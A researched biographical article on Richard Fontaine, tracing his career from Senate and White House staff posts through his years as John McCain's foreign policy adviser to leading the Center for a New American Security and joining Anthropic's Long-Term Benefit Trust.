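# Richard Fontaine: his career from Senate staff to the Center for a New American Security and Anthropic's trust

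## Education and first posts in Congress, the State Department and the White House

Richard Fontaine is an American foreign policy specialist who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security. He was previously an aide to a Senate committee, to officials at the State Department and the White House, and to Senator John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate. In June 2025 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board.

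Most of the dates in the table come from Fontaine's current CNAS biography, *Richard Fontaine*, and two CNAS press releases, *Center for a New American Security Names New President* (2012) and CNAS (2019), on his appointment as chief executive. The dates of his fellowship in Australia come from the US Studies Centre's *Richard Fontaine*. Spirit of America, a charity on whose advisory board he sits, lists his World Economic Forum position in its *Richard Fontaine*.

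| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, one year | English teacher | Japan |
| Undated | Legislative assistant for the Middle East and South Asia | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| Undated | Posts in the South Asia bureau and in the office of Deputy Secretary Richard Armitage | State Department |
| Undated | Policy analyst, Asian Affairs directorate | National Security Council (NSC) staff |
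| 2003–04 | Associate director for Near Eastern affairs | NSC staff |
| 2004–08 | Foreign policy adviser | Senator John McCain |
| 2008 campaign | Foreign policy adviser | McCain presidential campaign |
| After the November 2008 election | Minority deputy staff director | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 2009–12 | Senior adviser and senior fellow | CNAS |
| 2012–19 | President | CNAS |
| July–August 2016 | Alliance 21 fellow | US Studies Centre, Australia |
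| 2019 to present | Chief executive | CNAS |
| 2021–25 | Member | Defense Policy Board |
| 2025 to present | Trustee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Undated | Adjunct professor | Georgetown University |
| Undated | Chairman, Global Agenda Council on the United States | World Economic Forum |
| Current, start undated | Executive director, North America group | Trilateral Commission |

### Education

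Fontaine grew up outside New Orleans. In the French-American Foundation's 2019 interview, *Richard Fontaine, President of the Center for a New American Security*, he recalled an early interest in politics and in the rest of the world. He said he "got hooked" at Tulane University, in New Orleans, where he learned that people could study international relations and make a living from it.

Fontaine graduated summa cum laude (with highest honours) from Tulane with a BA in international relations. He then took an MA in international affairs at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, which trains many of the people who work in the city's foreign policy institutions. CNAS also says he "attended" Oxford University, a word people tend to use for study that did not end in a degree, but does not give his college, subject or length of stay.

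Neither CNAS nor the universities and foundations that publish biographies of Fontaine say when he earned his two degrees or spent his year in Japan. In 2012 CNAS said only that he had worked in Japan; later biographies say he taught there. He presumably went before he took the Senate job, which CNAS counts as the start of his foreign policy career, but the year could have fallen before, between or after his degrees.

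### The Senate Foreign Relations Committee

That first job was on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where CNAS gives his title as legislative assistant for Middle East and South Asian affairs. The committee reviews treaties and nominees for ambassador before the full Senate votes on them. It also handles bills on matters such as foreign aid and monitors how the executive branch conducts foreign policy.

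For most of its history, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had no experts of its own to help it scrutinize the executive branch. *Committee on Foreign Relations United States Senate* (2000), the committee's handbook on its history and procedures, quotes its first chief of staff, Francis Wilcox, as saying that senators had to get their speeches written at the State Department and that the executive branch prepared the committee's reports. A 1946 law provided for professional committee staffs. The Foreign Relations Committee started with four employees and by October 2000 had 48, including clerical workers, to serve 18 senators.

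With a staff that size, one aide could easily end up covering two regions. In 1999, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Legislative Calendar* (2000), a single subcommittee covered the Middle East, Arab North Africa and eight South Asian countries from Afghanistan to Sri Lanka. It handled Arab-Israeli questions, Persian Gulf security, export promotion, terrorism, the drug trade and oversight of American aid. Subcommittees generally had no staff of their own, so the full committee's aides also did this work. Fontaine's brief matches that subcommittee's territory, though he may have arrived after 1999.

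Since 1979 the committee has had separate majority and minority staffs, each under its own director. None of the biographies states which one Fontaine worked for. He was probably on the Republican staff, because Ryan Evans, the editor of the national security website War on the Rocks, called him a Republican in *5 Questions on Foreign Policy and Drinking Matchups with Richard Fontaine* (2014), and Fontaine did not correct him. Whether the Republicans were the majority or the minority depends on the year. A researcher could probably find out which staff employed him, since the Secretary of the Senate publishes the name, title and salary of each committee employee twice a year, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

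An aide in such a post prepares decisions for someone else to make. Before a hearing, the aide reads the file, talks to the State Department and foreign embassies, and drafts the senator's questions for the witness. Before a vote, the aide may write an amendment and recommend a position. The senator votes and answers to voters for it. An aide's advice can settle a matter in practice, particularly on a subject the senator has no time for, but it leaves little trace, because a bill doesn't show which clauses began as staff memos.

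Megan Reiss has described the work in similar terms. She had a similar job in the office of Mitt Romney, a Republican senator who sat on the same committee. In LegBranch's podcast interview *Megan Reiss, National Security Policy Advisor for Sen. Mitt Romney (R-Utah)*, she said her main responsibility was advising him on "big, tricky" questions of national security. She also said that policy aides in a Senate office usually follow a couple of committees each.

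Job titles are a poor guide to how much an aide did. *Congressional Staff*, a Congressional Research Service study of aides in members' personal offices, found that career ladders are short, that aides can take on substantial responsibilities quickly, and that members have wide discretion over what their staff do. Committee staffs are organised differently, but the same caution applies to them. A "legislative assistant" for two regions might have been a junior researcher or the person whose judgement the senators relied on, and no public source shows which Fontaine was.

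### The State Department

Fontaine moved from the Senate to the State Department's South Asia bureau, where, according to Spirit of America, he worked on India, Nepal and Sri Lanka. He had already covered all three countries as a Senate aide, a job that mostly involves reacting to what the administration proposes or has done. A regional bureau instead runs the daily relationship with a group of governments. Its officers draft instructions to the embassies, write briefing papers for senior officials before meetings, and gather the department's view when another agency asks for it.

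His other post in the department was in the office of Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state and the department's second-ranking official. Staff in such an office sort the papers that come up from the bureaus, send back those that fail to answer the question, and make sure the deputy secretary has read the right pages before a meeting. The position carries no authority of its own, but it gives a young official a view across every region and a senior patron who knows his work. Armitage later sat on CNAS's board and backed Fontaine there. In a 2012 CNAS press release, he called Fontaine "a great asset to our team at State". This is the only comment on these years by someone Fontaine worked for, but it came from a board member of the organisation that was promoting him, and it mentions nothing specific that Fontaine did.

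Fontaine worked in Armitage's office sometime between 2001, when Armitage became deputy secretary, and 2003, by which time Fontaine was at the NSC. It is unclear which of his two State Department posts came first. CNAS lists his early jobs in reverse chronological order and names Armitage's office first, which would make the bureau the earlier post. The World Economic Forum's *Richard Fontaine* also names Armitage's office first but uses chronological order, which would make the bureau the later post. Probably neither organisation intended to show which of the two came first.

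### The National Security Council staff

The National Security Council is where the president discusses foreign and defence policy with the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials. Its staff works in the White House complex, in directorates that each cover a region or a subject. The departments often disagree, and much of the staff's work is to define their disagreements clearly enough for the president or the cabinet to settle them. Aides call the departments together, write papers setting out the options, prepare the president for calls and visits, and then check that the departments carry out the president's decisions.

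Fontaine worked in two directorates. According to CNAS, he was a policy analyst in Asian Affairs, where he covered Southeast Asia, a region neither of his previous jobs had covered. In 2003–04 he was associate director for Near Eastern affairs, the American government's term for the Middle East and North Africa. CNAS does not state the order of the two posts, but the Asian one probably came first, because he went to work for McCain in 2004, the same year the Near East job ended. If so, he held at least three jobs in about three years, first with Armitage, then on Southeast Asia and then on the Middle East.

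Preparing decisions is more clearly separate from making them at the White House than in the Senate. An associate director is a working-level staff member, below the senior director who heads the directorate and several steps below the president. He may draft the options, and may influence the outcome a good deal by choosing which ones to include and how to word them, but he does not make the final choice. Fontaine's time there overlapped with the first year of the Iraq war, but no biography or interview connects him with the decisions of that year, or credits him with any decision at the Senate committee or the State Department.

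### How far the biographies can be trusted

Nearly everything above about Fontaine himself traces back to one account of his career. Perry World House's *Richard Fontaine*, from the University of Pennsylvania, and UC San Diego's *Richard Fontaine* repeat CNAS's wording almost sentence for sentence. Organisations that host a speaker or fellow usually print the biography he sends them, so five pages that agree about his time at the NSC are closer to one source than to five. These biographies are also sometimes out of date. Perry World House lists him as a current member of the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Defense Department, although his term ended in 2025. The World Economic Forum still lists him as president of CNAS.

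None of this is a reason to doubt that he held the jobs, since they were government posts, many former colleagues would notice a false claim, and Armitage vouched publicly for one of them. But the biographies give only titles, and the interviews do not fill in the details. Evans asked him, as someone who had served on the NSC staff and in Congress, whether President Obama's foreign policy suffered from bad ideas or bad process. Fontaine criticized the policy without drawing on his own time in the White House. When the French-American Foundation asked about his work for McCain, he talked about it with some warmth, but the earlier jobs came up only in the interviewer's summary.

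The only real conflict over dates concerns Fontaine's move to McCain. At least one online summary of his career says he advised McCain's 2008 presidential campaign from 2004, three years before the campaign began. The mistake can be traced to a 2012 CNAS release, which dated his work for the senator to 2004 to 2008 and, in the same sentence, listed the campaign as a separate job without dates. CNAS later put his time with McCain at "more than five years", and Fontaine told the French-American Foundation it was five. Those figures are hard to fit into 2004 to 2008, as he was still at the NSC for part of 2004. They fit better if they extend into 2009 and include his months on the Armed Services Committee, where McCain was the senior Republican, a post the 2012 release omits.

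## Foreign policy adviser to John McCain, 2004 to 2009

Fontaine went to work for McCain in 2004, after working on the NSC staff. He wrote *What would John McCain do?* for The Hill a year after the senator's death in August 2018. The author's note dates his service to McCain from 2004 to 2009, which suggests that he counts his months on the Senate Armed Services Committee as part of it.

A senator's foreign policy adviser does much the same work as a committee aide, but for one senator, and also drafts letters and speeches and travels with the senator. Some of the work is humble. Once, when McCain invoked the Great Depression in a Senate floor speech against a protectionist measure, Fontaine stood behind him holding up huge photographs of Smoot and Hawley, the members of Congress who sponsored the 1930 tariff law that many economists think made the Depression worse.

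In *The Death of Political Courage* (2018), a remembrance published in The Atlantic two days after McCain died, Fontaine recalled that the two of them had watched all of Ali G, Sacha Baron Cohen's spoof interview series. McCain then wanted to be a guest on the show, and his staff advised against it.

Fontaine and McCain also argued. In an NPR interview from the same week, *McCain Put Issues Before Politics Of The Day, Fontaine Says*, Fontaine said that McCain would get heated and he would argue back. McCain would then catch himself, call Fontaine "old pal", though McCain was four decades older, and return to the issue.

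### The 2004 delegation

Fontaine's first trip abroad with McCain was a congressional delegation (an official trip by members of Congress and their aides) in the summer of 2004. He was in his twenties and did not yet know the senator well. Andrew Shapiro, then Senator Hillary Clinton's defence and foreign policy adviser, also went. *Remembering John McCain's First Overseas Trip with Hillary Clinton* (Shapiro, 2018) gives the itinerary as Latvia, Estonia, Norway and Iceland. The other senators were Lindsey Graham, Susan Collins and John Sununu, all Republicans like McCain. They went to the Baltic states mainly to hear about the threat from Russia, and to Norway and Iceland to look at the effects of climate change.

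Clinton joined the group in Estonia. That evening McCain took everyone to dinner on the main square in Tallinn and ordered several rounds of vodka shots, then a bottle. According to Fontaine, they ended the night with a walking tour of the old city while the Secret Service looked on and an American embassy officer followed with the rest of the vodka. Shapiro also remembered the drinking, because McCain ordered him to help finish the last bottle.

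Fontaine and Shapiro give slightly different accounts of the stop in Iceland. Fontaine wrote that they had stopped for a few hours to refuel and were due to meet the foreign minister beside the Blue Lagoon, a large thermal pool. The minister was running late, so McCain proposed that they rent bathing suits. In Shapiro's account, they went to the lagoon after a lunch with Icelandic officials. Both say that McCain took questions from journalists while standing in the water, and Shapiro said that he, Graham and Fontaine were in the water with him.

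Neither man mentions any work Fontaine did on the trip, but an aide in his position would normally help arrange the meetings and brief the senator before each one. McCain usually kept travelling staff to a minimum, according to Shapiro, which suggests that Fontaine had some standing with him. Fontaine later went with McCain to Antarctica and to the military hospital at Landstuhl in Germany, where McCain spoke with badly wounded soldiers. In Hanoi, he watched McCain tour his old prison before meeting Vietnam's leaders to discuss better relations. In Uzbekistan, he watched McCain sit with some of the few remaining dissidents.

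### The ban on cruel treatment of detainees

In December 2002 the Defense Department approved harsher ways of interrogating suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, including hooding, stripping, stress positions and using dogs to frighten them. It withdrew most of these within months, after criticism from inside the military, but abuse of prisoners continued. McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, wanted a law against it.

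McCain's push gathered force in September 2005. On the 16th, Ian Fishback, an Army captain who had served in Afghanistan and Iraq, wrote to him. In *Statement for the Record*, Fishback (2017) repeated the letter's line that if Americans abandon their ideals under attack, "those ideals were never really in our possession". Fishback and two sergeants had described routine harsh treatment of captives in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Iraq Abuse Allegations Get McCain Moving*, McCain demanded on television that it stop and said that Armed Services Committee staff were investigating. He also met Fishback.

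On 5 October the Senate voted 90 to 9 for McCain's ban, which he had attached to a military funding bill, but Human Rights Watch (2005) warned of stiff opposition from the White House and House Republicans. A month later McCain added the same wording to a second defence bill, presumably in case the first failed. Both bills became law, on 30 December 2005 and 6 January 2006.

The McCain Amendment, as people called it, had two main parts. Garcia (2007), in *Interrogation of Detainees*, a study for Congress, explained them:

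- Interrogators dealing with prisoners in the Defense Department's custody may use only the techniques listed in the Army Field Manual. This does not bind the CIA, and the department can rewrite the manual.
- No American agency may subject a prisoner anywhere in the world to "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment". The law defines this as treatment that the US Constitution would forbid, which leaves room for argument, because courts judge some conduct by its circumstances and might allow more in a war zone than in a police station.

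The ban did not appear to stop the government from handing prisoners to countries that might mistreat them. House and Senate negotiators also added a legal defence for interrogators who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that their actions were unlawful. The ban still had a practical effect on the military. In September 2006 the Army issued a new manual that expressly prohibited eight techniques, including waterboarding, mock executions, hooding and the use of dogs.

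Fontaine was McCain's foreign policy adviser throughout, but in his recollections he mentions the 2005 law only in passing and does not say what he did on it. He has described his part in a related fight in late 2006, when the Bush administration wanted to weaken the Geneva Conventions' protections for prisoners. He told McCain that the issue was important but few people understood it, and that McCain might well lose and would get no credit if he won. He then said he thought it was the right thing to do. McCain answered that he would fight "even if it costs me everything". Fontaine wrote that McCain meant the Republican presidential nomination.

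This is the clearest example of Fontaine advising McCain on a decision, although the only account of the conversation is his own, from a tribute he wrote twelve years later. McCain seems to have mostly made up his mind before Fontaine tried to persuade him. *Foreign Policy Brain Trusts*, the Council on Foreign Relations' guide to McCain's 2008 advisers, confirms that Graham and McCain opposed the administration's attempt to reinterpret the conventions. Fontaine considered the result a quiet success that left the conventions intact. He does not name the bill, but it was presumably the Military Commissions Act of 2006.

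### The Iraq surge

McCain wanted more American troops in Iraq years before President George W. Bush agreed to send them. CNAS's *Working Case Study* (2020) covers this in detail. Fontaine was running CNAS when it published the study, which is a reason to be careful with the study's praise of McCain, but the study also includes details a tribute would have left out.

McCain first visited Iraq in August 2003, a few months after the invasion. Most of his briefings were upbeat, but in Basra a British lieutenant colonel noted that his own promotion would never need the Senate's approval, and told McCain that a violent insurgency was coming. Within days McCain was calling for more troops on the radio. He later made his case at the Pentagon to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, who disagreed entirely. Fontaine was not yet working for McCain, so he cannot have suggested the call for more troops.

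Over the next three years McCain kept returning to Iraq, where he pressed his hosts to let him leave the planned route and talk to people they had not chosen. He wrote newspaper articles with Senator Joseph Lieberman, sent Bush letters proposing changes in strategy and regularly brought outside experts to his office. He also wanted the troops to fight differently. General David Petraeus, whom he knew, was drafting an Army manual on counterinsurgency, which puts protecting the population ahead of hunting insurgents.

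In November 2006 the Republicans lost the midterm elections, largely over Iraq. A month later the Iraq Study Group, a commission that Congress had set up, recommended withdrawing troops. McCain called its report a recipe for defeat, visited Iraq again and sent Bush a four-page letter with a detailed plan. On 10 January 2007 Bush announced that he was sending about 20,000 more troops, an increase that became known as the surge. McCain, Graham and Lieberman then helped defeat a series of attempts in Congress to stop the surge or force a withdrawal.

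Graham probably overstated McCain's role when he said there would have been no surge without him. The White House had been reviewing its strategy since September 2006, and CNAS concedes that it is unclear what changed Bush's mind. It is more certain that McCain kept Congress from ending the policy before anyone could see whether it worked. According to the CNAS study, he and his allies did this partly by painting Democrats who opposed the surge as hostile to the military.

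The study does not mention Fontaine. An adviser in his job would normally have worked on the letters, the meetings with experts and the trips, but no source credits him with any of them. The nearest thing to evidence is a comment he made to the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, which sounds like a firsthand memory. Grisales (2018), in *A void to fill*, quoted him as saying that McCain spoke to "everyone from commanding officers to privates" and that they felt they had to be straight with him.

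### The 2008 campaign

Randy Scheunemann coordinated the foreign policy team for McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. He had done the same job in McCain's 2000 campaign and had founded a group in 2002 to build support for overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Fontaine was one of the advisers, but apparently not one of the most prominent. The Council on Foreign Relations profiled the people the campaign identified as its main national security advisers, and he was not among them.

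Reporters that year wanted to know which of two Republican schools of thought influenced McCain more. Realists judge a policy mainly by whether it serves American interests, rely heavily on diplomacy and allies, and are wary of wars to remake other countries. Neoconservatives want the United States to use its power, including military force, to spread democracy and confront hostile governments, with or without the approval of international bodies. The realists around McCain included Henry Kissinger and Richard Armitage, Fontaine's former boss at the State Department. Scheunemann and the writers Robert Kagan and William Kristol were on the neoconservative side.

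In April 2008 The New York Times reported that the two camps were competing for influence. According to UPI's summary of the story (2008), the realists, whom the Times called "pragmatists", worried that the neoconservatives were gaining ground. The campaign denied there was a split. Richard Williamson, one of its senior advisers, said that McCain listened to both sides (The New York Sun, *Adviser Says McCain Will Be Balanced on Foreign Policy*).

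The denial is hard to accept in full. Even the British ambassador, who had no stake in the campaign, reported tension between the camps in a leaked letter to his prime minister, according to The National Interest's *Foreign Policy Advisory Index*. But the contest was probably more lopsided than the Times suggested. CJR's *McCain Not So Torn on Foreign Policy* (2008) pointed out that Scheunemann handled the foreign policy information that reached McCain, while Kissinger admitted that he generally had no input into McCain's speeches. It also found that only one of the pragmatists the Times named, Brent Scowcroft, had opposed invading Iraq, so most of the supposed rivals had agreed on the decade's largest foreign policy question.

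None of these reports puts Fontaine in either camp. His work for Armitage might suggest he sided with the realists, and his admiration for McCain's support of dissidents might suggest he sided with the neoconservatives, but both are weak evidence.

Fontaine also spoke for the campaign in public. In *Old flame cited as part of McCain's Latin experience*, Robles (2008) covered an October conference panel at which Fontaine, whom she called McCain's senior foreign policy adviser, made the case for McCain's experience in Latin America. Fontaine noted that McCain was born in Panama and had travelled widely in the region, then mentioned a Brazilian girlfriend from the 1950s whom the press had just tracked down. The remark spread online within hours, and Fontaine called the reporter to say it was "a bad attempt at humor". It did no lasting damage to his reputation, even with the other side. Richard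 Danzig, who advised Barack Obama, later paid tribute to him as an opponent.

### The Senate Armed Services Committee

McCain lost to Obama in November 2008 and returned to the Senate, where he was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee. The committee oversees the Defense Department and writes the annual bill authorising its spending. Fontaine became deputy director of its minority staff, the aides who work for the party with fewer seats. A minority staff cannot decide which hearings the committee holds or which bills it takes up, so it mostly helps its senators prepare to question witnesses and amend the majority's proposals.

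This job appears in an official record, unlike most of Fontaine's early ones. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Challenges Facing the Department of Defense* (2009), the transcript of a hearing on 27 January, lists him among the aides present as "deputy Republican staff director", under Joseph Bowab, the director. The witness was Robert Gates, whom Obama had kept on as defence secretary. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman, opened with the main business of the year, which was moving troops from Iraq (where there were about 140,000) to Afghanistan (31,000). He also wanted to reform how the Pentagon buys weapons, because its 95 largest programmes had overrun their original estimates by almost $300 billion in total.

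Staff do not speak at such hearings, so the transcript does not show what Fontaine contributed. The job gave him a management title and a wider view of the defence budget than he would have had as one senator's adviser. He left for CNAS in 2009 after only months in the job.

### What Fontaine took from McCain

Fontaine has talked more about McCain than about anyone else he worked for. Shortly after the senator's death, Kuo interviewed Fontaine for The Diplomat in *Essence of American Leadership*. Fontaine said McCain believed the United States had a unique responsibility to lead, and so supported strong alliances, a robust military, and democracy and human rights abroad. Asked what other leaders could learn from McCain, Fontaine began with "Put principle above politics."

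Fontaine wrote in a 2019 article for The Hill that McCain had shaped his thinking. He called McCain both an idealist and a realist, and said he often turned to that combination when he considered current problems. He also suggested what McCain would have said about protests in Hong Kong, tariffs on China and the war in Afghanistan. He admitted that he was imagining these views, and that McCain had often surprised him even when Fontaine worked for him. It is therefore hard to separate McCain's opinions from Fontaine's.

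The claim that McCain put principle first is better supported in some cases than in others. His political advisers warned him that the 2006 fight over the Geneva Conventions would lose him votes and donations, but he went ahead. He also took a risk in backing the surge, Fontaine's other favourite example, because most Americans opposed it. But according to CNAS, he did not always press his case hard when he briefed Bush after his trips, and was reluctant to oppose the president, perhaps because he was already thinking about the 2008 election.

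Fontaine also admired McCain's willingness to admit mistakes, the largest of which was the Iraq war. In his last memoir, McCain wrote that the war could only be judged a serious mistake and that he had to accept his share of the blame. When NPR raised this, Fontaine agreed that McCain had come to think so and gave him credit for admitting it. Fontaine did not say whether he himself thought the invasion was a mistake.

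Earlier in the same interview he had praised McCain's support for the surge. A person can consistently regret starting a war and think that sending more troops was better than losing it, and Fontaine seems to believe at least the second. In 2019 he wrote that the rise of ISIS, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq in 2014, had "tragically vindicated" McCain's criticism of the complete American withdrawal in 2011.

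## Fellow, president and chief executive at the Center for a New American Security

Fontaine left the Senate in 2009 for CNAS, a think tank that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy had founded in February 2007. Both founders had just joined the Obama administration. Campbell handled East Asia at the State Department, and Flournoy was the Pentagon's senior policy official.

The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, described CNAS as "founded primarily by moderate Democrats". CNAS calls itself bipartisan and takes no positions as an institution, so its reports officially represent only their writers' views. Republicans such as Armitage have sat on its board, but Democratic presidents have hired heavily from it. By February 2021, at least 16 former affiliates were working for President Biden, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors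 at CNAS* (2021).

Officials make the decisions, but a think tank can work out a proposal in more detail than they have time for and get it to them shortly before they decide. It also gives people a place to work while their party is out of power, and they take their ideas with them when they return to government.

### US-India relations

Fontaine's first large project was on India, which he had covered at both the Senate committee and the State Department. He had also gone there with McCain days after the November 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai. In an interview with Haniffa (2010) for the Indian news site Rediff, he said that other think tanks had one or two India specialists, but he knew of none that was studying in depth, as CNAS was, how India fitted into the rest of American foreign policy.

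Fontaine's old boss Armitage and Nicholas Burns, another former senior State Department official, chaired a working group that met at CNAS over eight months in 2010. The Hindu called the two chairmen the resulting report's principal authors and said Fontaine had guided them. Armitage gave him more credit, telling the audience at the launch that "the fellow who started it all is Richard Fontaine".

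In *Natural Allies*, Armitage, Burns and Fontaine (2010) started from the claim that India's rise was good for the United States, and that the United States should therefore help India become a great power. They wrote that neither the United States nor India wanted to contain China, but their main reason was that China was more likely to rise peacefully if the large democracies around it were also strong.

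They then worked out what each government would have to change. The United States should:

- publicly support a permanent seat for India on the UN Security Council
- negotiate an investment treaty and sell India more advanced technology, which meant taking subsidiaries of India's space agency off an export blacklist
- back India's entry into the four groups of countries that coordinate controls on sensitive exports
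- stop asking India to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, which would have required it to give up its weapons.

India should fix a new law that could make suppliers of nuclear equipment liable for up to 80 years. Because of such disputes, the two countries had still not begun the nuclear trade they agreed on in 2007. India should also let foreigners own more of its defence companies and relax the rules that make foreign arms sellers invest in local industry.

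The argument was weakest on the Security Council. India had voted with the United States only 30 percent of the time in the General Assembly the year before, and the two disagreed about Iran, Burma and sanctions. Armitage and his co-authors admitted that bringing India into such bodies carried short-term risks, but thought the long-term benefits outweighed them. They expected India to cooperate more once it had American support, but proposed little beyond closer dialogue to make sure it did.

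They also wrote very little about Pakistan and nothing about Kashmir, the territory that India and Pakistan both claim. When Haniffa asked whether this was deliberate, Fontaine said "not entirely", then explained that a long discussion of such disputes would have drawn attention away from everything else. That was probably sensible if he wanted officials to adopt the other recommendations, but they left out one of the main obstacles to the partnership.

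Fontaine has described how CNAS tried to get its ideas adopted. Before the launch, he discussed them with officials at the State, Defense and Commerce departments, the NSC, the trade representative's office and Pacific Command. CNAS gave the administration advance copies a week before publication and sent others to Congress, shortly before Obama was due to visit India. On 8 November Obama told India's parliament that he looked forward to a Security Council with India as a permanent member. Others had been urging the same thing, so it is hard to know whether CNAS made any difference.

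### Internet freedom and grand strategy

In March 2010 CNAS hosted the launch of a Senate caucus on internet freedom and began a study of the subject. In *Internet Freedom*, Fontaine and Rogers (2011) distinguished two ideas that people often confused. Freedom *of* the internet means being able to speak and organise online without censorship or surveillance. Freedom *via* the internet is the more disputed idea that an open internet helps bring democracy to authoritarian countries.

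The Obama administration said it was promoting only the first. Fontaine and Rogers thought it should admit to promoting the second as well, since it was paying to train dissidents and supply them with technology. They acknowledged that the evidence was mixed. Egyptian protesters had organised on Facebook, but their protests grew after the government shut the internet down. Iran had used social media to identify its opponents. They still considered the policy worth the risk, mainly because authoritarian governments would gain an advantage if the United States stopped.

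They recommended that Congress ban American companies from giving autocratic governments the private data of dissidents when the purpose was clearly to suppress legitimate speech. They also recommended looser export controls on tools that dissidents could use.

Fontaine returned to internet freedom after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Washington had routinely criticised other governments for monitoring people online, but now "the tables have turned", Fontaine (2014) wrote in *Bringing Liberty Online*. He argued that the United States still needed an internet freedom strategy, though the revelations had made it much harder to persuade other countries.

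He also worked on the management of diplomacy and on grand strategy, a country's broadest plan for using its power. He and Kristin Lord, CNAS's director of studies, edited the center's *America's Path* (2012), a collection of essays by four strategists for whoever won that year's presidential election. He was president of CNAS by the time it came out.

### The promotions of 2012 and 2019

The board made Fontaine president on 17 May 2012. He succeeded John Nagl, a retired Army officer who had taken a post at the US Naval Academy. Nathaniel Fick remained chief executive, and CNAS did not explain how he and Fontaine would divide the work. Flournoy, back from the Pentagon, was chief executive by 2016, and Victoria Nuland, a former diplomat, held the post later. Fontaine stayed president throughout. On 21 February 2019 the board made him chief executive in Nuland's place.

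The 2012 announcement quoted three prominent supporters: Richard Danzig, the board's chairman; Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state; and Armitage. The 2019 announcement quoted Campbell, who was now chairman; Flournoy; and Armitage again. All except Armitage were Democrats who had served in Democratic administrations or advised Democratic candidates.

CNAS quoted Danzig, Fontaine's opponent in the 2008 campaign, as saying he had respected Fontaine then and admired him now. Fontaine's appointments are stronger evidence of his standing than this praise, because by 2019 the board had watched him work for more than nine years. His party may also have helped him, since a centre founded by Democrats is more convincing as a bipartisan institution with a Republican in charge.

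### The 2016 statements against Trump

Between the two promotions, Fontaine publicly opposed Donald Trump, his own party's candidate for president. ENEWSPF's *Open Letter to Donald Trump from GOP National Security Leaders* (2016) reproduces a letter from that March with 95 names, including Fontaine's. Scheunemann and Kagan, from the neoconservative side of McCain's 2008 campaign, also signed it. The signers called themselves "committed and loyal Republicans" and promised to work to prevent Trump's election. They objected to his plans for trade wars, his demands that allies pay for protection and his support for torture, the issue on which Fontaine had advised McCain ten years earlier.

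In August, Fontaine and 49 other former officials from Republican administrations went further in a *Statement by Former National Security Officials*. They wrote that none of them would vote for Trump, who they thought "would be the most reckless President in American history". They described themselves as having held senior posts, though Fontaine signed as a former associate director at the NSC, a less senior post than that description suggests.

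CNAS allows its staff to take part in politics in a personal capacity, so his signatures did not break its rules. Signing probably ended any chance he had of a job in Trump's first administration, and it may have reassured Democrats on the board.

### *Lost Decade* and the pivot to Asia

Fontaine set out his foreign policy views most fully in a 480-page book he wrote with Robert Blackwill, a former diplomat who had also signed both statements against Trump. *Lost Decade* (Blackwill and Fontaine, 2024) examines what happened to the "pivot to Asia", a US policy meant to put Asia first in diplomacy, trade and military planning, partly because of China's growing power. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, announced the policy in a 2011 magazine article, and Obama confirmed it in a speech to Australia's parliament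 that November.

Blackwill and Fontaine think the pivot to Asia was the right policy but that the United States never carried it out. According to *A Real Pivot to Asia Is Critical to U.S. Interests*, an announcement from the Council on Foreign Relations, where Blackwill worked, they blame domestic concerns, wars in the Middle East and commitments to European allies, which kept diverting attention and resources meant for Asia. The Biden administration began a partial shift in about 2021, but by then China was stronger and the American position in Asia was weaker than when the pivot began.

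They recommend:

- strengthening alliances in Asia
- joining the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, and reducing risky economic dependence on China
- spending more on defence, and moving forces from Europe and the Middle East to Asia
- giving European allies a central part in policy towards China.

According to CFR, they rank the failure to respond to China among the three worst American foreign policy mistakes since the Second World War, along with the 1965 escalation in Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2018, Fontaine had not given his own verdict on the Iraq invasion, but this one is at least as harsh as McCain's.

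Reviewers have given reasons to question how unusual the lost decade was. A review in the journal Contemporary Southeast Asia, also called *Lost Decade* (2024), opens by describing American policy in the region since 1945 as alternating between "heightened attention and benign neglect". If that is right, the 2010s were closer to the normal pattern than to a historic mistake, and a new pivot would probably fade too.

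Small Wars Journal raised a different problem when it interviewed Blackwill and Fontaine in 2024. Russia and China had grown closer, and China was giving Russia industrial and technological support during the war in Ukraine, so moving American forces out of Europe might help one of China's partners. They want to keep America's vital commitments in Europe and the Middle East, but those commitments kept the first pivot from succeeding. Their plan depends on future presidents resisting pressures that presidents of both parties gave in to during the 2010s.

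Fontaine's commentary in early 2026 shows the same tension between Asia and the Middle East. On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran. CNAS lists an interview with him headlined "U.S. Is Close to Degrading Iran Militarily but Very Far from Regime Change". It also lists an article he wrote with his CNAS colleague Lisa Curtis about how a delayed U.S.-China summit raised the stakes of Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's visit to the White House.

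### CNAS's research on AI

Under Fontaine, CNAS has studied AI mostly as a military technology and as an area of competition with China. In September 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on reducing the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*.

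A larger project involves unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on what AI means for their armed forces. Diplomats call such talks "Track II" because participants do not represent their governments and can explore ideas without committing anyone to them. In June 2024 a foundation renewed its funding for the talks for two years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024). One aim is a shared glossary. Two sides that define "autonomous weapon" differently can agree on a sentence about it but disagree about what it permits.

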